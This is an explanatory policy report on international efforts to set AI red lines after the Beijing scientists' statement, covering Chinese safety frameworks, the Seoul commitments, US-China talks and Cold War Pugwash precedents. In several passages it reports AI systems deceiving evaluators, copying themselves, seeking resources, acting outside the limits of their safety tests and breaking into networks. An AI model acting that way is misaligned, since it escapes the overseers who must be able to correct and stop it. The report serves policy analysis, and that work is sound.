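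China is willing to ban some AI services outright. A binding regulation on AI companions prohibits offering virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The ban has no qualifier like "unduly" that needs interpretation. No comparable Chinese rule forbids an AI system that can copy itself.

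The frameworks can still turn into rules, and fairly quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the following year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but think China's system is likely to turn its framework into binding tools much sooner. If any of the five red lines becomes law in China, it will probably be as a clause in a technical standard.

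### Red lines, bottom lines and jobs

The idea of red lines can appear in Chinese documents under other names, so searching for the words "red line" is a poor way to measure uptake. The week after the dialogue, Xue Lan spoke of international "bottom lines" on safety, including keeping AGI under human control and preventing misuse by extremist organisations. A few days later, at the China Development Forum, Xue called for better cooperation with the United States. AI Safety in China thought these remarks might mean that Chinese diplomats were open to such limits, given Xue's influence in policy circles. That is a hopeful inference from one adviser's interview, but Xue had signed the statement days before and was defending much the same position to a domestic audience. This is the closest thing in the public record to direct transmission of the statement's ideas.

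TC260 also uses the phrase "bottom line", and in version 3.0 it promises to hold firmly to a safety bottom line. Chinese officials use the same language about food, finance and many other subjects, so it is very weak evidence that the dialogue influenced TC260.

At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2025, speakers used the term "red lines" mostly for concerns other than those in the Beijing statement. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that government advisers wanted the state to set red lines because of threats to jobs and data security. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, wanted careful scrutiny of AI that merely replaces workers without improving a service or helping the environment. Xue Lan, who had signed the Beijing statement, suggested clear red lines for AI applications, but the discussion was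 mostly about employment. "Red lines" is an ordinary phrase in Chinese politics, and its use at Boao is better described as ordinary usage than as a success for the statement.

### Two readings of Beijing's intentions

Observers disagree about what the official documents mean. Some see growing concern about catastrophe, and several recent statements support them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This was the first time he is known to have done so about AI specifically, according to the *Forum*, a discussion hosted by DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, had already written that version 2.0 of the framework brought existential risks into policy considerations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by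 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects three pages of similar remarks by Chinese leaders and scientists. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it had reason to choose encouraging quotations, but the quotations are real.

The other reading is that economic development and political control come first. Version 3.0 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. Officials who fear that AI will escape human control partly fear that it will escape the party's control. The DigiChina discussion raises a similar doubt about Xi's speech, since it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do.

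Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the same conference, says more bluntly that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake, and that regulators still concentrate on information security and content. Some people its researchers spoke to blamed American chip controls, which leave Chinese developers with less computing power for testing. The Asia Society expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing, and proposals about bad actors using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks to do better.

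The sceptics have the stronger case on what China has required of anyone. Z.ai's missing framework fits their account, and so does the fact that China has only issued advice on rogue agents but has banned virtual girlfriends for teenagers outright. But the sceptics seem too confident about the direction China is taking. Two months after the conference, TC260 included models that deceive their evaluators and seize resources in a document that Chinese regulators will use as a yardstick, and those are loss-of-control risks rather than misuse by bad actors. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a description in May 2026 that fits both sets of facts, saying that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind what it thinks.

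## Have governments agreed on red lines internationally?

Governments have not adopted any of the five Beijing red lines in an international agreement. The clearest limit on AI that American and Chinese leaders have both affirmed is that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit is not on the Beijing list and has no legal force. Otherwise, officials have mostly agreed to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

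### Seoul, May 2024

Ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue, on 21 and 22 May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu AI was among the sixteen, and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI signed later.

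This sounds like a red line, but the words "unless adequately mitigated" make it more lenient. A model that could steal from banks through cyberattacks without human help would cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, whatever safeguards its developer added. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer could release that model behind a good filter and would decide for itself whether the filter was good enough. If two companies found the same ability in their models, one could shelve its model and the other could sell it without either breaking its commitments. The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty, so Zhipu AI could miss the deadline for publishing its thresholds without breaking any law.

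Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement, which is also non-binding. They recognised that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. Their examples of evasion included deception and autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing red line on replication uses almost the same phrase, and the ministers covered three of the five Beijing dangers. However, they called these dangers risks and did not prohibit any of them. They planned to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced a general declaration without thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

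The similar wording might come from the Beijing statement. Concordia AI made a puzzling remark about British officials in Beijing, and if some of them did attend the dialogue, they could have brought the wording to the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. But researchers and companies were already discussing autonomous replication in these terms, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that the wording came from Beijing.

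China sent a representative to the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, which is the official document closest to the scientists' Beijing list. China's reasons are unclear, but it was probably not avoiding AI governance altogether, since it had issued a joint declaration on the subject with France two weeks earlier.

The ministers in Seoul did hear about the Beijing statement from Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI. His organisation was one of ten from academia and civil society at the session, and it later published his remarks. He asked governments to agree on concrete red lines and offered the five from Beijing as a source of ideas, mentioning deception and autonomous replication. He also called for an international network of testers to look for early warnings, and for common procedures to follow if a system crossed a threshold, such as requiring human oversight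 until somebody had proved it safe. To show that China could contribute, he pointed to safety tests at a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories, one of them BAAI. Officials usually settle the text of ministerial statements before ministers arrive, so his speech probably came too late to change the one from Seoul.

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, for their governments' first official talks on the risks of AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any limits, and they held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

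Biden and Xi achieved more at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, but China had not. This is a red line in the ordinary sense, since it is meant to hold whatever the military benefit of crossing it. It is also narrow, because the two leaders did not mention the systems that detect incoming missiles. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have complied. The understanding is recorded only in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, and neither government gave the other a way to check compliance.

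Biden and Xi limited which decisions their own armed forces may hand over to a machine, an issue that none of the five Beijing red lines covers. This limit was probably easier to agree on because no leader wants to lose control of those decisions and no company makes money from selling machines to make them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, run the campaign. Its text, which appears in French in *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are operational and robustly enforced. Such an agreement would be less than a treaty, but the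 organisers hoped that a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would start negotiations on a binding treaty.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support the Call. At least ten of the 24 Beijing signatories are among them: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng from China, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Dawn Song and Robert Trager from elsewhere. BAAI, FAR.AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) joined as organisations. Z.ai's support therefore means somewhat more than it did in Beijing, where only its chief executive signed. ByteDance is not on the list. (The "SAIF" that does appear there is the Safe AI Fund, a different organisation from the Safe AI Forum.)

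Some employees of the American developers that were absent from Beijing also signed the Call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their employers did not join. The politicians on the list are mostly former heads of state and ministers, along with some serving legislators, and none of them currently runs a government.

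So many people could sign the Call partly because it does not endorse any particular red line. The organisers give only examples, and credit the one on replication to Chinese and American scientists. That example would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It does not cover trivial improvements, which the Beijing wording does. It also drops the requirement for human assistance, so human approval alone would be enough.

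Their other examples include help with weapons of mass destruction and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. None deals specifically with power seeking or with deceiving regulators. Instead, the organisers suggest limits on what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and manipulation of large populations. These limits cover the abuse of AI by people in power, which is the biggest gap in the Beijing list. Governments, as the main users of surveillance systems and weapons, would also find them harder to accept.

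The American government replied within two days, without naming the Call. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The administration did support at least one international rule on catastrophic weapons. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with a verification system that used AI.

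Other governments responded more politely. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months, attended by representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and others. They name no representative of the American or Chinese government. The same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons, came up at every workshop, which the organisers take as a sign of convergence. This overlap is encouraging but unsurprising, since people who attend workshops on AI red lines have usually read the same reports.

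The organisers also write that leaders including China's premier, Li Qiang, and the US vice president, JD Vance, have voiced support for binding international guardrails. This is hard to believe of Vance, because at the Paris summit in February 2025 he warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for.

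### Washington and Shenzhen

Official talks between the United States and China resumed only after Trump and Xi agreed to restart them at a meeting in Beijing in May 2026. By September both countries had new reasons to talk. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several incidents from that summer besides the attack on Hugging Face, including cases in which models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot acted outside the limits of their safety tests. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which probably made agreement easier.

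Trump did not want limits on AI, writing as Xi's visit to Washington began that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on the same day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not refer to machines smarter than people. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new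 term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council was using "AI" the next day.

According to China, the first meeting of this dialogue had already taken place. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson, who said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that month's trade talks in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but officials had already met in Geneva. Both announcements promised another exchange by the end of November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session or counted the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date.

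The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has explained who would staff it, which incidents count, or what should happen after an alert. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital network during a test, the laboratory might take a week to notice, as OpenAI did in July. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to admit to. A prompt warning could stop Washington from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the Chinese state, a danger that Christopher LaRoche raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But the channel would not prohibit either country from building such agents.

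According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions under human control. Sharing methods could eventually lead to shared tests for red lines, but neither government has promised such tests.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on a limit for military AI. His wording varied within a single interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small skirmish. "Involved" is also vague, because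 it covers an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account does not confirm it. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) quote Xi as asking for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. They do not mention military AI. Xi may have agreed to something in private, but until China confirms it, the 2024 nuclear understanding is better established.

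Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation aimed at controlling the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

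### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is in one way a step back from Seoul, where Google and Meta had promised to set their own limits on risk.

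The United Nations has created forums for discussing AI but has not set rules on what AI systems may do. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. On 23 November 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel them to do so, and others will have to press for the framework after his second term ends on 31 December.

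One international treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and to consider whether to ban some uses. It does not cover national defence and sets no limits on the abilities of frontier models.

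| Beijing statement | Closest international result by early December 2026 | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Seoul ministers listed unapproved replication as a possible severe risk | No, and China did not sign |
| Power seeking | Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control | No |
| Help with weapons | Seoul ministers listed help with chemical and biological weapons | No, though older treaties ban the weapons themselves |
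| Cyberattacks | US-China incident channel, if it covers them | No, and it works only after an incident |
| Deception | Seoul ministers listed it as a way to evade oversight | No |
| Registration, audits and market access | None worldwide | – |
| Developers must show that models stay within the lines | Seoul companies set and judge their own thresholds | No |
| A third of research budgets for safety | None | – |

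### The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits most often appeal to competition. According to the German Marshall Fund, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" before Xi's visit and argued that his leadership and regulatory powers were protection enough. If the first country to build a much more capable system gains a lasting advantage, even a short delay could be disastrous for a rival, and a country that kept its promises would lose to one that cheated.

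When asked about competition, Bessent said that it had nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans involved in launching major military operations. A limit that both countries observe need not change which of them is ahead. The same reasoning applies to a rule against AI systems that copy themselves, because an American system that nobody can shut down does not help the United States win. It applies less well to a rule against self-improvement, because self-improvement may be the fastest way to get ahead. The reasoning also depends on each country being able to check that the other is complying.

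The Global Call's organisers point out that rivals have agreed on limits before. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons both date from the Cold War, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The organisers also cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as proof that smaller countries can act without the great powers. But five of its European members, all bordering Russia, decided in 2025 to leave it because they felt threatened. An AI treaty without the United States and China would also leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

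Kratsios raised a different objection, sovereignty, at the Security Council. On this view, elected governments should answer to their own citizens for how they regulate AI, and an international body would be slow and unaccountable. Supporters of red lines reply that a treaty binds only countries that choose to join it. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* proposes that national governments write the limits into their own laws and issue the licences, while an international body sets common methods for audits and checks compliance.

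That answers much of Kratsios's complaint, but it defends the Beijing plan less well, because under that plan a country that failed an audit would lose access to foreign markets even if it had never agreed to the rules. Smaller countries have a stronger sovereignty argument than the United States, since they would probably have to accept standards written by Washington and Beijing. The American government already reviews frontier models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary, so it apparently objects more to giving foreigners a say in the checks than to the checks themselves.

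The third argument is that nobody knows enough yet to write good limits. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate about existential risk was premature until there was a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is hard to argue that there is nothing dangerous to regulate, but the worry about definitions still applies. If the Beijing line on replication had been binding law in 2024, governments would have had to ban models such as Llama 3.1 as soon as researchers showed that the models could copy themselves, even though the copies harmed nobody. Companies would then have had good reason to lobby for repeal, and the next red line might have been harder to pass.

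Supporters say governments don't need to settle the definitions first. The organisers of the Call want scientists and diplomats to work them out together, starting from the thresholds companies already use and from expert work such as a March 2026 report on AI and chemical weapons by the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. Governments can also sign a treaty that they expect to revise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty each time. An AI treaty could let governments tighten limits on cyberattacks in the same way, since testers can at least count the networks a model breaks into, but for power seeking they would first have to agree on what to count.

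## Can talks among scientists change what states do?

The Beijing signatories wrote that scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War by coordinating, and that humanity needs to coordinate again. The history supports a more modest claim, that talks among scientists probably helped with two arms agreements that leaders also had other reasons to sign. AI looks like a harder subject for such talks than nuclear weapons were, because private companies build it and limits on it are difficult to check.

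### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat in the Pacific. Everyone on board fell ill and one man died. The following year Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. In 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there, paid for the meeting. The scientists came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, as the historian John Krige explains in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). The Pugwash conferences still take place, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran them for many years.

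An essay in Noema presents Pugwash as the model for the AI dialogues and credits it with influencing at least five arms agreements. The essay's author co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, so he had reason to like the comparison. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, named six agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash's proposals, but he also had an interest in crediting it, because he was writing to persuade his government to keep supporting the group.

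The first agreement on both lists is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Scientists at Pugwash had discussed fallout from the start, and Krige points out that even the US State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public concern about fallout. That is evidence that the scientists, along with journalists and a large protest movement, influenced public opinion.

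In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December. But the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis, which had nearly led to nuclear war that October, probably did more than any conference to make both leaders want an agreement.

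### The treaty on missile defences

Historians' best evidence that Pugwash influenced states is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. American scientists had worked out in the 1960s why such defences might be dangerous. If one country could shoot down a hundred missiles, its rival could build a few hundred more, probably at lower cost. Defences would also work best against the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first.

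Soviet scientists did not find this obvious, and American scientists at Pugwash worked hard to persuade them, as Evangelista and colleagues describe. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Some Soviet scientists knew people in the political leadership, and Soviet negotiators eventually used much the same argument.

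The fullest account is *Unarmed Forces*, for which Evangelista studied archives in Moscow and concluded that the scientists' efforts had mattered. A review in Physics Today, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, calls the book's argument powerful. The argument is weakest on the link between the scientists and the leaders, because hardly any record survives of what the scientists told them. Pugwash also met in private, which *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) describes as one of the difficulties for researchers.

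Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the treaty. They wanted better relations with Washington, and they may have decided that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that draws heavily on Evangelista, concludes that the talks, if they had any effect, were necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them, but probably not necessary for the final outcome.

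Evangelista's publisher acknowledges that many observers think the influence of Pugwash and similar groups was negligible. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the 1972 treaty used it to seek national advantage as well as stability and disarmament. A government can therefore sign an arms treaty because it expects to gain on its rival, without having learned anything from scientists.

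"Negligible" seems too strong, since the Soviet scientists changed their minds and the American argument reached Moscow. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Kubbig (1998) also found in archives that the conferences were an important forum but had clear limits.

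### What made the talks useful

The missile-defence case suggests how such talks can work. Scientists from rival countries meet often enough to trust one another and come to share an understanding of a technical danger, which they explain to officials at home. When leaders later want an agreement, for whatever reason, experts on both sides already understand a proposal and can vouch for it.

Whether talks among scientists change what states do depends on the scientists' access to people in power. Pugwash participants included Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, who later ran American foreign policy. At the Beijing dialogue, only the Chinese side had participants of that standing.

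Pugwash may have compromised its aims to gain access to governments. Japanese scientists at Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and some thought the American and Soviet delegates betrayed the 1955 manifesto by accepting nuclear deterrence. According to Krige, Pugwash became more politically orthodox as it gained prestige. The AI dialogues may be moving in the same direction, since the London signatories accepted AI systems that the Beijing list would have forbidden.

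### Why AI is harder

The American and Soviet governments owned the missile defences they agreed to limit. No government has that kind of monopoly on AI, as David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He adds that organisations of governments usually do not invite companies, so a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could leave out the people who build AI.

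Compliance was also easier to check. A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads fallout that other countries can detect, and a missile-defence site needs radars large enough for satellites to see. Governments limited these first and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. More than sixty years later, a treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force. Hidden AI training is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, and a copied model is harder to find than either. On this evidence, the red lines most likely to become treaties are those that governments can check, which do not include deception or power seeking.

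Commercial rivalry is another problem. AI companies often say they cannot slow down because of China, but Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks they feel the most pressure from one another. If so, the companies would still race even if American and Chinese scientists trusted one another completely, and governments would have to restrict all the companies at once. Governments also expect far more from AI than Soviet leaders probably expected from missile defences by 1972, so they would be giving up more.

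The comparison gives some reason for hope. Chris Meserole, who helped start a separate series of US-China talks, argues in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that useful nuclear norms began between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread. Norms for AI could develop the same way. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the same talks, thinks AI safety may even be an easier subject than state behaviour in cyberspace, where governments mostly accuse one another of breaking rules that nobody can verify. Safety is more technical, and no government wants to lose control of its own AI.

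### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The talks that Meserole helped to start are older than the scientists' dialogues. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying have discussed AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute fund the meetings, which take place in neutral countries, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024). Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, so this group had the kind of access to the American government that the Beijing dialogue lacked.

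The group published nothing for its first few years, which Meserole thinks helped people speak openly. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. A military that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers may conclude that it too must move quickly and skip safeguards, and the memos were meant to counter that reasoning. The teams also played crisis games in which, for example, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the games, was careful not to reveal which country's weapon it was. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

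Participants had agreed that people should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and they are proudest that Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024. The dialogue may well have helped on the Chinese side, but the American government had already made the same promise in 2022 and did not need the dialogue to arrive at it. Xiao Qian, a leading member of the Chinese team, made a more modest claim. She thought the group had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

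The governments' own talks in Geneva in May 2024 fit the theory poorly. The experts had been meeting for more than four years by then, so some of their ideas should have been ready. Yet Ryan Hass, an American participant, later called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Even when experts have prepared ideas, officials still need to agree beforehand on what their meeting will cover.

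AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals that two members of the group, one from each side, published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines that would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", a military hotline for incidents involving AI, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

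Most of these limits are narrower than the Beijing red lines because they concern how the two countries' militaries use AI, not what every AI system can do. Governments can give orders to their militaries, so the proposals avoid the problem of controlling private companies. Verification is still a problem, since a cyberattack looks much the same to its victim whether a person or a machine started it.

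The hotline also depends on someone answering it. Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that they will not talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over in minutes.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Later that month, both announced their channel for AI incidents. Xiao Qian had suggested better communication about such incidents in the Tsinghua report in June, so the experts' ideas may have reached officials. But officials could also have thought of the channel themselves, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and the idea is an obvious one to borrow.

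### Three objections

Critics of talks with China doubt that the Chinese participants can speak freely, and the history of Pugwash gives them some support. The Communist Party chose China's delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, told them what to say and questioned them when they came home. China left Pugwash after its first nuclear test in 1964. Krige replies that Western delegates were not fully independent either, since a presidential adviser such as Wiesner could be relied on to present Washington's views without coaching. Political control can also be useful to the other side, because delegates who have to report to the party afterwards are quite good at passing messages to it, even if they are poor critics of its policies. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* makes a similar point about Chinese experts today, whose views are not official policy but help to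 shape the debate at home.

The complaint that experts produce documents and governments do nothing is harder to answer. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked for years on a glossary of AI terms, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticises them for never finalising one that both sides accept. They published separate American and Chinese glossaries instead. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese one, answers that the aim was to find out why the two sides define things differently. Knowing that is useful, but Jiang was still asking for a shared definition of human control in 2026. Without one, both governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

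Edelman, who has worked in government, defends the talks by arguing that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and need other people to explore ideas that officials can later disown. This only helps if officials can use the ideas. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has institutions that combine the skill to test models with authority over security and diplomacy. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, the forum now also works on more practical questions, such as how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise one another's safety tests and investigate incidents together. Officials are more likely to find this work useful than another statement of concern.

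The remaining objection is that talks may give away secrets or weaken the case for competing with China. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls in Beijing, argued the opposite. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her argument that talks let Washington see where China's AI is going and where it is vulnerable, and might even help it exploit those weaknesses. This may reassure Americans, but it would give a Chinese security official a good reason to cancel the next meeting. Cold War hawks were similarly suspicious of Pugwash, which American critics called a Communist front and Soviet critics called a tool of Western imperialism.

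The worry about competition has some basis, because Chinese participants use these discussions to argue against American policy. In the June report, Xiao Qian asked Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. But people can listen to that argument without accepting it, and the American government kept its chip controls out of the official talks in September. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told China Daily (2026) that the two countries could compete vigorously and still reduce shared risks. The United States and the Soviet Union did roughly that in 1972, when they limited missile defences but kept building missiles.
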